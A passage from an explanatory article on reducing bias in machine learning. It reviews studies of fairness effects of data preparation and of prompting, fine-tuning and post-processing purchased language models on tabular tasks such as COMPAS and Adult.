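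No results seem to have appeared. In February 2026, dblp's list of publications by the lead researcher, Gianmario Voria, included the plan but no paper reporting its outcome. The experiments may be finished but unpublished.

The same group has also tested individual preparation steps. In a pilot of 45 experiments, reported in *Contextual Fairness-Aware Practices in ML*, Parziale, Voria and colleagues (2025) applied eight practices to five datasets. Fairness changed significantly on all three measures for German Credit and on none for Adult. They rated methods of filling in missing values among the most cost-effective for German Credit. But Schelter and colleagues had found that this dataset has no missing values, so any effect presumably came from another part of the processing or from chance.

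*Fairness on a budget, across the board* (Parziale, Voria and colleagues, 2025) then expanded the work to 5,940 runs with more kinds of model. Mutation testing, which here meant altering the input data, for example with random noise, gave the most consistent improvements in classification. It had been the least effective practice overall in the pilot, which suggests that the pilot's 45 experiments were too few to support recommendations.

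Both studies summarise each practice with a ratio of lost performance to the change in unfairness. A practice that improves both measures can get the same ratio as one that worsens both. If accuracy rises from 80% to 81% and the unfairness gap falls from 10 points to 8, the ratio is (80 − 81) / (8 − 10) = 0.5. If accuracy instead falls to 79% and the gap grows to 12 points, the ratio is (80 − 79) / (12 − 10) = 0.5. The researchers sensibly advise readers to look at the separate changes too.

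Neither study compared ordinary data preparation with reweighing or any other specialised method. The studies give a team some reason to check how its routine steps affect fairness, but FATE's main question remains unanswered.

### When the training data can't be changed

A team that builds on a purchased language model can still adjust the prompts, the fine-tuning data and the model's outputs. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a proposed format for describing bias-reduction methods, counts prompt changes as pre-processing because prompts are also input data.

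To test prompts, Li and colleagues turned each row of a dataset into a sentence and asked GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, to predict the outcome. Most prompts included 16 solved examples. For the COMPAS data, the table shows accuracy as a percentage and the parity gap in percentage points.

| Examples in the prompt | Sex: accuracy | Sex: parity gap | Race: accuracy | Race: parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
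| None | 64.2 | 23.6 | 64.3 | 60.8 |
| Chosen at random | 59.1 | 21.3 | 63.0 | 39.3 |
| Some labels deliberately reversed | 51.6 | 25.0 | 43.8 | 23.5 |
| Balanced by group and outcome | 64.0 | 1.5 | 60.8 | 55.1 |
| Favourable examples from the disadvantaged group, chosen by a search program | 64.6 | 5.4 | 60.4 | 11.1 |

Balanced examples almost eliminated the gap between men and women but left a very large one between racial groups. Reversing labels narrowed the racial gap, but the model then did worse than random guessing. The search program did better on both gender and race. Even so, the conventional models with bias reduction had smaller gaps on average across the six tasks, and their accuracy was 11.1% higher in relative terms.

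More capable models did not change this result on Adult. Li and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-v3.2 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking. With the eight prompting methods, the average parity gap between men and women was 21.0 points, compared with 10.8 for the conventional models. Newer models have since replaced some of these and may respond differently to examples.

Fine-tuning worked better than prompts, probably in part because the models could learn from the whole training set instead of 16 examples. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini and a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B. When they first applied a pre-processing method to the fine-tuning data, the parity gap in each model fell by about 40% on average compared with ordinary fine-tuning. On COMPAS, for example, correlation tuning cut GPT-4o-mini's racial gap from 43.2 points to 11.7. Methods designed for conventional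 datasets can help a team that has no access to the model's original training text.

A tool can narrow the gap between groups by making the model worse at its task. On the Adult income dataset, training data debugging reduced GPT-4o-mini's gap between men and women from 16.8 points to 1.7. But the model's average recall, the share of people in each outcome class that it identified correctly, fell from 79% to 57%. A model that gave everyone the same answer would score 50%. Much of the apparent fairness therefore arose because the model had largely stopped distinguishing high earners from low earners.

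On average, fine-tuning cost $8.32 and took 1.1 hours for each task and method. The price is low for one product, but the fine-tuned models were not significantly fairer than conventional models in any of the 18 comparisons. For decisions based on tabular data, a team might do better to train its own small model.

These tests used yes-or-no predictions, so they don't show whether the same methods would reduce stereotypes in a chatbot's written answers. A team can check such answers with prompts that differ only in the person's group. The chatbot team that Boufaied and colleagues interviewed did this.

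If the purchased model produces scores or decisions, the team can also post-process them. *BiasGuard* (2025) describes a system for models that cannot be retrained. For each new case, the system generates artificial data and uses it to adjust the model's prediction. The paper also cites an estimate that only about 16% of research on reducing bias has examined post-processing.

A bank that buys its model can set group thresholds without access to the supplier's data, but it must still collect some data of its own. It needs the group membership of new applicants and, to equalise true positive rates, reliable outcomes for a sample of past cases.
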